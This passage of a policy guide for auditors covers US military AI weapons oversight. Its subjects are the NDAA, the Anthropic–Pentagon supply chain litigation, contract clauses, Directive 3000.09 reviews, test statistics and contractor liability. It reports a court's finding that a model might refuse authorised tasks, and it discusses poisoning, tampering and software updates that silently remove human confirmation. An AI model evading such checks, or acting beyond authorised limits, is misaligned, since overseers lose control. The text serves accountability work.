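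The fiscal 2026 NDAA affects AI contracts mainly through two sections. Section 1533 creates a team to write the department's framework for assessing AI models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework must cover performance standards, development documentation, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department might buy, set levels of assessment based on the risk of the final use, and create a process for submitting and approving uses.

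That last process could be valuable to an auditor because, if it works, it should leave a record that someone proposed using the ranking software to recommend targets and that someone else approved it. An auditor could also use such records to find out when a headquarters starts using a general-purpose model for targeting, which may not appear in budget and contract records.

The ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 may also help. One of them calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, which a contracting officer could turn into an abort requirement. But Congress set no minimum level of performance and left "governance structures" undefined. The definition of "major" systems that the department must assess excludes those used only for research and testing, so a prototype could avoid the mandatory assessment until the Army deploys it.

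Section 1513 requires the department to develop a security framework against threats such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The department must then amend its procurement rules "or take other similar action" so that AI contractors follow the framework. It must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed, citing a January 2026 strategy memo in which Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Compliance with section 1513 is not evidence of human control, because a secure munition can still attack without human approval. Security still matters to human control, though, because tampering could defeat a control that otherwise works.

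Two other sections apply to intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 6602 calls for contract terms that let one agency reuse another's AI systems, and section 6603 for testing standards for common uses of AI. Reuse saves money, but an auditor would need to check that the tests covered the second agency's use as well as the first's.

None of these sections specifies an action that an operator must take. People have pointed to the license terms for AI companies' models as a source of such requirements.

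### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented dispute over such terms began with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. The department had used a government version of Claude since March 2025, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

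In autumn 2025, during talks about using Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" language.

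Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

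Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defense. Formal notices followed in early March, and the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Emil Michael wrote "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

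The department had used two laws for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It has won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in late March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech, denied it due process and misused 10 U.S.C. 3252, a law about the risk of an adversary sabotaging military systems. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor.

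The second case concerned a designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, a different supply chain law. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. The court was reluctant to manage military AI purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

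Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work. The California judgment against the parallel designation still stood when the appeals court ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing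 Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. It is unconfirmed whether the court has decided on a rehearing or whether the government has appealed the California judgment.

### What a usage restriction proves

The California court found that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it through the software, directly see how the department used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. If the Army had run the invented munition's ranking software on Claude and let the munition attack trucks by itself, the Army would presumably have broken the agreement, but the policy alone wouldn't have stopped the munition.

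The appeals court's majority relied instead on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. The two findings can both be true, because a company can train a model before delivery to refuse certain requests and have no control over it afterwards. A usage policy shows an auditor what the customer promised, while a trained refusal is part of the product, so a laboratory can test it by giving the delivered model a few hundred targeting requests.

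Such a test would have to be repeated for each new model. The California order explains that developers can't update Claude like ordinary software and have to replace the whole model, and that cloud providers and the department test each replacement before approving it. The department could use this approval step for change control if it included the targeting requests in the test.

A usage restriction also applies to the supplier's product rather than the weapon, so the Army could comply with Anthropic's ban by using another company's model to choose the trucks.

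### OpenAI's language

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the Anthropic talks collapsed. According to the excerpts it published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI announced amendments within days, mainly on surveillance, and the wording now in force is unconfirmed. Anyone quoting the agreement should check the company's current text, and ideally the contract itself.

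Because of the word "where", a clause that forbids a use where the law requires human control adds nothing where the law has no such requirement. No federal statute in force requires an operator to approve each attack by a conventional weapon. The clause's reference to department policy brings in Directive 3000.09, but the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the department itself interprets. A government lawyer could even argue that the directive never requires "human control", so the prohibition never takes effect.

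Here is how three kinds of clause might apply to the invented munition if the supplier's model chose or ranked the targets.

| Clause | Search mode with senior approval | Search mode without a required review | Homing mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Allowed | Arguably allowed, since the directive is policy and not law | Allowed |
| No use where law, regulation or policy requires human control | Probably allowed | Arguably a breach | Allowed |
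| No lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably allowed |

The middle clause turns a serious breach of department policy into a possible breach of contract, which gives the supplier a reason to object and perhaps a right to leave. It could do more if it refers to a dated edition of the directive. OpenAI has said that its agreement holds the department to the standards in force at signing, even if the government later loosens them. If the contract does that, the 2023 rules would still apply to OpenAI's models after the department revises the directive, but so would the flexibility in those rules.

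According to the California order, Amodei wrote in a leaked internal memo that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". OpenAI had just won the business his company was losing, so his remark isn't good evidence about the safeguards. Technical safeguards could in principle do more than a contract clause because they can block a request, but an auditor would need the specification and test results to know whether they do.

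### Who should set the limits

The department holds that elected government, not suppliers, decides how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and wrote that the choice belonged to the commander in chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives." On this view, Anthropic's restrictions were also unnecessary. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported.

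Voters can't remove a software company, and a commander shouldn't have to wait for one during an attack. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic proposed that the department call the company in real time for exceptions to its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, but even a rarely used exception process could be slow when a commander needs a quick answer.

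Anthropic replied that it agreed about who makes military decisions. Amodei wrote on February 26 that the company had never objected to particular operations and that current technology could not safely handle some uses. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, so it is hard to call the company's position a veto. In the appeals court, Anthropic had support from several technology trade groups, which filed a brief (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), and from a group of OpenAI and Google employees writing in their personal capacities.

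Anthropic's two limits rest on different kinds of argument. The limit on autonomous warfare was based mostly on reliability, like an aircraft maker's maximum speed, and good tests could eventually show that it no longer applies. The limit on surveillance was based partly on a claim that the law is out of date. Suppliers have no special authority on that question, and the department's democratic argument is stronger there.

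The department's argument assumes that elected officials have set the limits, but Congress has mostly left the limits on conventional autonomous weapons to the department. "Any lawful use" therefore often means whatever the department's own policy allows. Parnell's assurance does little to narrow those uses, because launching the hypothetical munition in search mode is already a form of human involvement.

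The Army can set stricter requirements without a supplier's permission or a new law. It could put the 10-second minimum and the 40-second cancellation into the specification for the hypothetical munition, test for both, and refuse to pay for a munition that fails. The government would then set the limits, and the company would have to build them into the munition.

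## Checking reviews, waivers and test reports

Even if the invented munition meets every term of its contract, its search mode means senior officials must approve it twice under Directive 3000.09 before the Army can field it, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review. An auditor who gets the review file can check much of it by comparing dates and version numbers.

The steps below follow the 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. A senior official told senators in May 2026 that the directive needed updating, so the auditor should first check whether the revision the White House ordered had replaced it by the date of the review.

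### Who approves what

The head of the service that wants a weapon has to submit it for approval, so a weapon that the Army wrongly considers exempt may never reach the reviewers. If the Army is unsure, it can ask a working group of officials from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. An auditor should request that group's advice, since it may show that somebody warned the Army. Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs a review.

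Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The table shows what the officials must verify.

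| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what people need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to keep to the limits commanders intend, or else to stop or ask the operator | No separate finding |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate finding |
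| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions |
| Operators | No separate finding | Training is available and in use, and trained operators can understand the controls |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will be consistent with them |
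| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

The limits on time and area are crucial to the search mode, but officials only have to check them in the design, when there may be no working munition. The directive's general policy requires tests to give confidence that a weapon stays within such limits, so an auditor should look for that evidence in the test reports. The fielding approval may not mention it.

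The fielding requirement on testing is weaker than it looks because the directive sets no pass mark. Officials verify only that the tests "assess" performance and reliability. The only result that tests must demonstrate in this part of the review is that engineers can quickly reprogram the software if it misbehaves.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
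- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel

These weapons still have to go through testing and legal review. This directive doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions, cyber tools or unarmed platforms, so it doesn't require either step for them.

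The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the easiest to stretch. The directive's definition includes munitions that lock on to a target after launch, if the unit's procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. The Army could argue that the invented search mode fits this definition. The argument is decent if an operator sees three trucks on a desert road, draws a box 300 metres wide around them and sets a one-minute limit. But if the operator draws a four-square-kilometre box where trucks might turn up, nobody has selected a target. The directive doesn't specify how high the probability must be, so the auditor needs the unit's procedures and the box sizes in the training course.

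An exemption also depends on how troops use the weapon. Combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. For example, a gun that is exempt because it shoots down drones over a base would need approval before a unit let it target the drones' operators.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver. The directive doesn't require the waiver to have an end date or conditions. The waiver lifts only the requirement for senior approval. The separate duties to test the weapon, obtain a legal review, certify that operators are trained and design for human judgment still apply. An auditor should therefore still ask for the test report if a programme office says the weapon had a waiver.

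### Legal reviews

The directive requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Even a version of the invented munition with only the homing mode should have a review, and the Army would struggle to explain a missing one.

In these reviews, lawyers assess whether a weapon is lawful in general. They consider whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a particular military target. They don't decide whether the strike on the truck was lawful, since that depends on what the commander knew that day.

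The most useful part of a legal review for an auditor is often the lawyers' factual assumptions. If they assumed that one operator would watch each munition, and the Army later assigned twelve munitions to each operator, the review no longer describes the weapon in use, even if the lawyers did careful work.

Reviews can also be too fast. The ten-day target for legal reviews in Hegseth's counter-drone memo may be enough for a familiar gun with a new sight, but it is very little time for software that an engineer first has to explain to the lawyers. The memo also directs approvers to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which leaves a useful record but also gives a hesitant reviewer a small reason to approve it.

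Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had replaced the memo by November 10. What he changed is unconfirmed, so an auditor should check which copy applied on the day of a review. The counter-drone memo doesn't cover the invented munition, which hunts trucks. But many counter-drone weapons are exempt from the senior review because they are supervised defences. For those weapons, the legal review may be one of the few checks by anyone outside the programme.

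### What Congress receives

The defense committees should already have the waiver notices and the annual reports on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA requires the annual reports, but their exact contents are unconfirmed, so anyone requesting a particular figure should first check the section's wording.

A committee could use the two documents together. Every deployed autonomous weapon under the directive should have an approval, a waiver or an exemption note. If the department reported nine deployed weapons, five with approvals and a sixth with a waiver, the committee could ask for the exemption notes for the other three.

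A programme office has a reason to prefer an exemption to a waiver, because a waiver triggers a notice to Congress, while an exemption note can stay in the office's own files. The word "lethal" might also leave a gap in the reporting rules, because the directive covers non-lethal weapons too and doesn't define a separate lethal class. The department could argue that a weapon meant only for destroying radars doesn't belong in the annual report.

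We haven't confirmed whether any annual report or waiver notice is public. The public evidence on senior reviews is old and limited. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through one. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told advocacy groups that he couldn't comment on individual systems. The services may have had nothing to submit or may have treated every candidate as exempt, and an outsider can't tell which.

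In June 2026 an official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", NDTV reported. Readers could check this claim against the annual report. If the report lists a deployed weapon that uses AI to select targets, the department would have to explain the discrepancy, and it might reply that nobody has used the autonomous mode.

The number of reviews should increase soon. According to the National Law Review, Army guidance from October 1 calls for faster fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, including "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles. Some of these may be exempt, but the rest need approval before formal development begins. If the Army has submitted nothing by late 2027, the committees should ask why.

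### Working through a review file

Suppose the auditor collects these records for the invented munition:

| Date | Record | Software version |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Army completes the preliminary design review | None yet |
| August 20, 2025 | Officials approve formal development | None yet |
| January 2026 | Army runs the operational test | 3.1 |
| March 2, 2026 | Lawyers sign the full legal review | 3.1 |
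| March 4, 2026 | Unit receives forty munitions | 3.1 |
| March 9, 2026 | Officials approve fielding | 3.1 |
| May 2, 2026 | Company installs an update | 3.3 |
| May 19, 2026 | Munition destroys the truck | 3.3 |

The auditor can start by checking the approval signatures. Officials approved formal development ten weeks after the design review, which would be a breach if formal development started in between. The company's invoices should show whether its engineers continued detailed design that summer. The Army may reply that a prototype project has no formal development phase, but the directive's fielding rule explicitly covers prototypes.

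The unit received the munitions five days before officials approved fielding. The Army broke the rule if it made them available for missions on March 4, even if nobody launched one. There could be an innocent explanation, such as an order to keep the crates sealed until the approval arrived. The auditor should ask for any such order and check its date.

The software versions are a bigger problem, because the test, legal review and approval all concern version 3.1, while the munition that hit the truck was running 3.3. The directive requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Suppose the release notes for 3.3 include "improved detection of vehicles under trees". The update may well need a new review if officials approved the munition for open country, but the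 Army has a better case for relying on the earlier review if they approved it for all terrain.

Even then, the directive requires appropriate testing of changes made after initial operational testing, and a legal review of modifications. If there are no such records for 3.3, the auditor can report a finding without arguing about "substantially".

Version numbers can be wrong, so comparing hashes is better. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. The hashes of the program, settings and model files in the test report should match those of the files on the munition.

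The software evidence package that MeriTalk described may help the auditor if the Pentagon's September instruction applies to weapon software, which is unconfirmed. The instruction also requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, so if the company used AI to rewrite the abort code, the auditor can ask who approved it.

An auditor should also ask for the state transition matrix, which shows how a system can move from one operating state to another. The invented munition might have states for circling, proposing a target, holding a confirmed target and attacking. In homing mode, it should be able to enter "attacking" only from "confirmed". If the matrix for version 3.3 adds a direct route from "proposed" to "attacking", the update has made that mode autonomous, even if the release notes list only changes related to trees.

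If the file contains an exemption note instead of approvals, the auditor should look for records that contradict each condition of the exemption. A training manual may describe an autonomous mode, or a target list may include people when the exemption allows only materiel. For a weapon that is supposed to be operator-supervised, tests of the abort function without a radio link are especially useful. The invented munition would quickly fail this check because it has an autonomous mode, is used to attack trucks rather than for defense, and carries explosives.

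### The proposed procedures

In the U.S. Senate, the Coons-Reed bill would put a similar review into law, though how much of the procedure the committee kept in S. 4784 is unconfirmed. The bill requires the first review before "prototyping or formal development", so the Army couldn't argue that the hypothetical prototype was too early to need one. The bill also covers AI capabilities, so it could apply to the ranking software, but it has an unclear exception for systems that aren't weapons.

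The bill would require fewer people to agree. The under secretary for research and engineering would conduct both reviews and would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. The policy under secretary would have no required role. A single responsible official is easier to question and might decide faster, but this one also promotes new technology and would be judging whether it is ready.

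Each verification would last three years, which improves on an approval with no end date because software and enemy tactics change. However, the bill sets no deadline for the next review and doesn't clearly order units to stop using the weapon in the meantime. It does require the new fielding review to proceed "as if it had not been deployed", which, read strictly, could mean that the weapon must come out of service.

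The bill requires a later review for systems verified under its own process or exempted under the directive. Read literally, this excludes weapons that officials approved under the directive and fielded before the bill became law. The drafters probably meant to include them, but a programme office could argue otherwise.

The bill would also count a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified, but it doesn't define the phrase. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 of the munition's software might share 98 percent of their code and differ only in how they choose a target. The wording seems to require that a variant resemble a system that has itself been verified, so an auditor should compare every new version with the one that the officials reviewed. If the Army compares each version only with the one before it, small changes can add up. The bill doesn't specify when a variant's own three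 years begin, and counting from the original verification is the safer reading.

The bill would let the research under secretary "temporarily" waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a real-world conflict or for a compelling national interest. The drafters may have meant "no longer than", but the clause as written permits long waivers without setting a maximum. It also doesn't require a separate notice to Congress. The secretary would have to report each year on how the department administers the whole section, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the report to list waivers.

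Gillibrand's bill, also in the U.S. Senate, relies more on telling Congress in advance. At least 30 days before fielding a weapon under one of the bill's exceptions, the secretary would have to certify in writing which exception applies. The certification would also have to include the approved limits on time and area, how operators supervise the weapon, summaries of the tests and legal review, and any substantial modification since the last certification. An auditor could compare each of those items with the engagement log. The committees could ask questions before the weapon is fielded, but the secretary wouldn't need their approval.

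Because the exceptions include semi-autonomous weapons, the secretary would apparently also have to certify every newly fielded homing missile. Officials who write that many certifications may start copying earlier ones, so identical wording for different weapons would be a warning sign.

Another problem is that the bill allows the department to develop an excepted weapon only if the secretary certifies that the weapon has completed realistic operational testing, which can't happen until the weapon has been developed. Congress would presumably fix this before passing the bill.

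The secretary would have to send Congress a separate notice 15 days before the first deployment of each category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could send it up to 48 hours after deployment. If the Navy had already deployed AI in the same category as the Army's ranking software, Congress might not receive another notice.

The invented munition couldn't use any of the exceptions while it had the search mode, so under the bill it would need its own authorisation from Congress. The secretary would have to request this, with a classified explanation of why a semi-autonomous weapon couldn't perform the same task. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its missions, and the authorisation would expire after three years.

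### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose the January test consisted of 300 flights in search mode, and the munition never attacked anything it wasn't authorised to attack. As with the abort tests, a clean record only limits how high the true failure rate could be. If each flight has a probability p of an unauthorised attack, and the flights are independent, the probability of n clean flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that would give a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

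(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 flights, p is about 0.01. When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, so the Army would need about 30,000 clean flights to lower it to 1 in 10,000.

| Clean flights | 95 percent upper bound | Unauthorised attacks in 2,000 missions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 190 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 0.2 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, so the last column isn't a prediction. It shows what the test hasn't ruled out.

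A single unauthorised attack in the 300 flights would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. The Army would then need about 473 flights in total, with no further failures, to support a bound of 1 percent. If engineers change the software to fix the fault, the flights with the old version may no longer count. An auditor should also ask for the flights that testers excluded as "no test", because a few failures among them could overturn the result.

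The Army couldn't easily fly 30,000 tests, which would take just over two years at 40 flights a day. Simulation is an alternative, and the directive encourages it for checking software changes. However, running the same simulated flight 30,000 times is closer to one test than to 30,000, and even a varied simulation can only include hazards its designers thought of.

The directive calls for reliability that matches the potential consequences but doesn't set a maximum rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A bound of 1 percent might be tolerable over an empty desert but indefensible over a town. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the auditor should ask which threshold the reviewers applied to this munition.

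### When the test doesn't match the war

The calculation only works if the munition had a realistic chance to fail on every flight. If only 60 of the 300 flights had a civilian vehicle in the search area, only those 60 are evidence about attacks on civilian vehicles, and the test supports an upper bound of about 5 percent on the rate of such attacks.

The flights may also not be independent. If the Army flew 30 a day for ten days, and low sun makes the software mistake buses for trucks, flights on the same day would tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, the Army effectively has ten tests instead of 300, and the bound is about 26 percent. Testing at more sites and in more kinds of weather can therefore help more than adding flights at the same site.

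The enemy will also change tactics after seeing the weapon. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A range officer who switches on a jammer at a scheduled time doesn't really meet that description. A better test would give an opposing team a budget, a few weeks with the munition and the freedom to choose how to try to fool it. The test plan should show how much freedom the team had.

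DOT&E's reports are often the most independent evidence on these points, though the office has lost many staff. It sends Congress an annual report and publishes an unclassified version, which usually discusses whether each programme's testing was adequate. That discussion is worth reading before the results. A $40 million munition would probably appear only if DOT&E had chosen to oversee it. Otherwise, the Army's own testers would write the main report. The National Law Review reported that, under the Pentagon's current plans, a joint task force for autonomous warfare would handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. Its testers might therefore not be independent either.

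DOT&E typically judges whether a weapon is effective, suitable and survivable. "Effective" roughly means that ordinary troops can accomplish the mission with it. The invented munition could be rated effective in homing mode even if its operators confirmed whatever the software ranked first.

To test the operators' judgment, the Army would have to give them bad recommendations. Suppose testers put a school bus at the top of the ranking in 40 of 200 trials, and the operators confirmed it 12 times. That would be strong evidence that the interface doesn't give people enough time or information. But even 40 correct refusals could be misleading, because operators who see a wrong recommendation in a fifth of the trials learn to expect one. In the field, the software might be wrong once in 500 recommendations, and after weeks of correct rankings a tired operator would be much more likely to confirm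 the bus.

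## Using contractor disclosures and incident reports

The companies behind the invented munition also make statements about it, and outsiders can get some of these more easily than the Army's test reports. A company might state in a delivery certificate, an annual report or a press release that an operator always controls the weapon. Although the wording may be the same each time, an auditor should give the certificate more weight than the press release, because a lie in the certificate could cost the company millions of dollars and a lie in the press release might have little consequence.

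### What a false statement costs

| Statement | Invented example | What a false one can cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification to the government | "These forty munitions meet the specification" | Triple damages, penalties and sometimes prosecution | Covers only what the agreement requires |
| Mandatory disclosure | A letter to the inspector general about faked abort tests | Suspension or a ban from government work for hiding the matter | Covers fraud and cyber intrusions better than honest failures |
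| Securities filing | "Our weapons keep a person in control" | Action by investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission | Has to matter to investors |
| Model documentation or usage policy | "Customers may not use this model to select targets" | Possible claims for deceiving customers | Describes a general product, or a rule for customers |
| Press statement | "A human is always in charge" | Usually only embarrassment | Too vague to check |

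Mandatory disclosures cover a narrow set of events. A standard federal clause requires contractors on larger contracts to report credible evidence of certain crimes, such as fraud and bribery, and of civil violations of the False Claims Act. A standard defense clause requires them to report many cyber intrusions within 72 hours. Neither clause requires a contractor to report an abort control that fails despite honest work, so an empty disclosure file doesn't show that the control works. Other transaction agreements may not contain these clauses.

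Securities filings cover only some of the companies. The start-up that wrote the ranking software probably files no annual report, and a $40 million munition could be too small for a large manufacturer to mention. When a filing warns that software "may engage unintended targets", an auditor should ask whether this has already happened or is only a possibility that the company's lawyers thought of.

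### When a false certification becomes fraud

A company violates the False Claims Act if it knowingly asks the government for money on the basis of a falsehood that is material to payment. The law applies to payments under other transaction agreements as well as ordinary contracts. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to look at its own test results.

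Suppose the agreement includes the 10-second minimum display. The company certifies that every station complies, although its engineers know that the delivered version accepts a confirmation after four seconds. The certificate is false, and the engineers' emails would help prove that the company knew it. If the agreement had required only "support" for human judgment, a fraud case would probably fail.

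Materiality is harder to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called the standard demanding. Making the 10-second display a condition of payment helps but doesn't settle the question, because courts also consider how the government behaves. If Army officials knew about the four-second display and paid anyway, the company has strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. The government's case is stronger if the Army has rejected other deliveries over the same fault. An auditor should therefore find out who in the Army knew about the fault, and whether they knew before the Army approved the invoice.

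The damages depend on what the faulty munitions are worth. If the Army paid $40 million for munitions worth $36 million, the loss is $4 million and triple damages are $12 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a court decided that a munition without the full display was worthless, the damages could reach $120 million.

Some advocates want companies to certify earlier, before a contract is awarded. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is fielded, and that certifying before award would reveal the relevant design choices. But a prototype's maker may not know how the finished weapon will behave, and an honest prediction that turns out wrong isn't fraud. Asking for facts that exist on the day of signing would be more useful, such as whether the software has any way to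 go from proposing a target to attacking it without the operator.

### Protection for employees who report

The company's engineers are the people most likely to know that a certificate is false. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and normally keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The Justice Department can take over the case or ask the court to dismiss it. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that these private suits violate the Constitution. It is unconfirmed whether a higher court has settled the matter.

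An engineer who doesn't want to sue still has some protection. The Act forbids retaliation against employees who try to stop false claims. Section 4701 of title 10 protects reports to Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the Justice Department, the defense officials who oversee the contract and the company managers responsible for investigating misconduct. It also covers subcontractors' employees, which matters for the start-up.

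Journalists aren't on the list, and the law doesn't allow anyone to give classified information to a person without clearance. The statute refers to contracts and grants, so a company working under an other transaction agreement might argue that its employees aren't covered. An engineer at such a company should get legal advice about coverage before reporting.

Whether a disclosure is protected also depends on its content. A claim that the Army is violating Directive 3000.09 may be a weak basis for protection, because the directive is internal department policy. A claim that the abort control fails and that the contractor certified it as working may be a stronger basis, because it describes both a possible fraud and a danger to people.

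An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. If the department denies relief, or takes no action within 210 days, the employee can sue. Even an employee who wins may therefore spend most of a year without a job.

### What a supplier can know

A supplier may sincerely say that it knows of no violation of its terms, but the strength of that statement as evidence depends on where its software runs.

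If the military uses a model hosted on the supplier's own cloud, the supplier can in principle see requests and answers, unless the agreement restricts what it may read or keep. It could notice thousands of requests to rank vehicles, but it would not see whether an officer checked the ranking or whether a strike followed.

On a classified network, the supplier usually has to rely on the customer or its own cleared staff to learn how its system is used. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. When the system is part of a weapon, the supplier may see nothing after delivery. The start-up could learn about the destroyed truck only if the Army sent back the log or asked for help with a fault, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from its statement that it was "not aware of any incident".

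After news reports in February 2026 that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, Anthropic declined to say whether the military had done so. The company said that any use had to comply with its usage policies, but this does not establish whether anyone followed them. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement that month, it said that it would supply models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep employees with security clearances involved. That arrangement could let OpenAI see much more of how the military uses its models than a supplier of embedded software can, but it is unconfirmed how much of the military's traffic those employees can read.

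The Pentagon has good reasons to limit what suppliers see. Requests to a targeting model could reveal where troops are about to attack, and every supplier employee who can read them is a potential target for foreign spies. The Army can still make the supplier's statements more useful by giving a few cleared engineers access to fault records but not to live mission data. An auditor should ask any supplier that vouches for human control what data it can see, how long it keeps that data and who last looked at it.

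### Gillibrand's reporting deadlines

Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate would require some suppliers to report incidents whether or not a certificate was false. The department would have to put a reporting clause into new AI agreements and add it to existing ones within 90 days of enactment.

The deadlines depend on the incident:

- For theft or attempted theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), foreign attempts to gain access, supply chain compromises and tampering, the supplier has 72 hours from discovery.
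- For serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", it has seven days.
- For anything the secretary adds to the list, the bill sets no deadline.

The secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress could learn of a theft up to 10 days after the supplier discovered it, and of dangerous behaviour up to 14 days after. The drafters seem to have cited the wrong subsection. The seven days start with a report under subsection (b), which is about guidance, but suppliers report under subsection (c). The intention is clear enough, but Congress should fix the reference.

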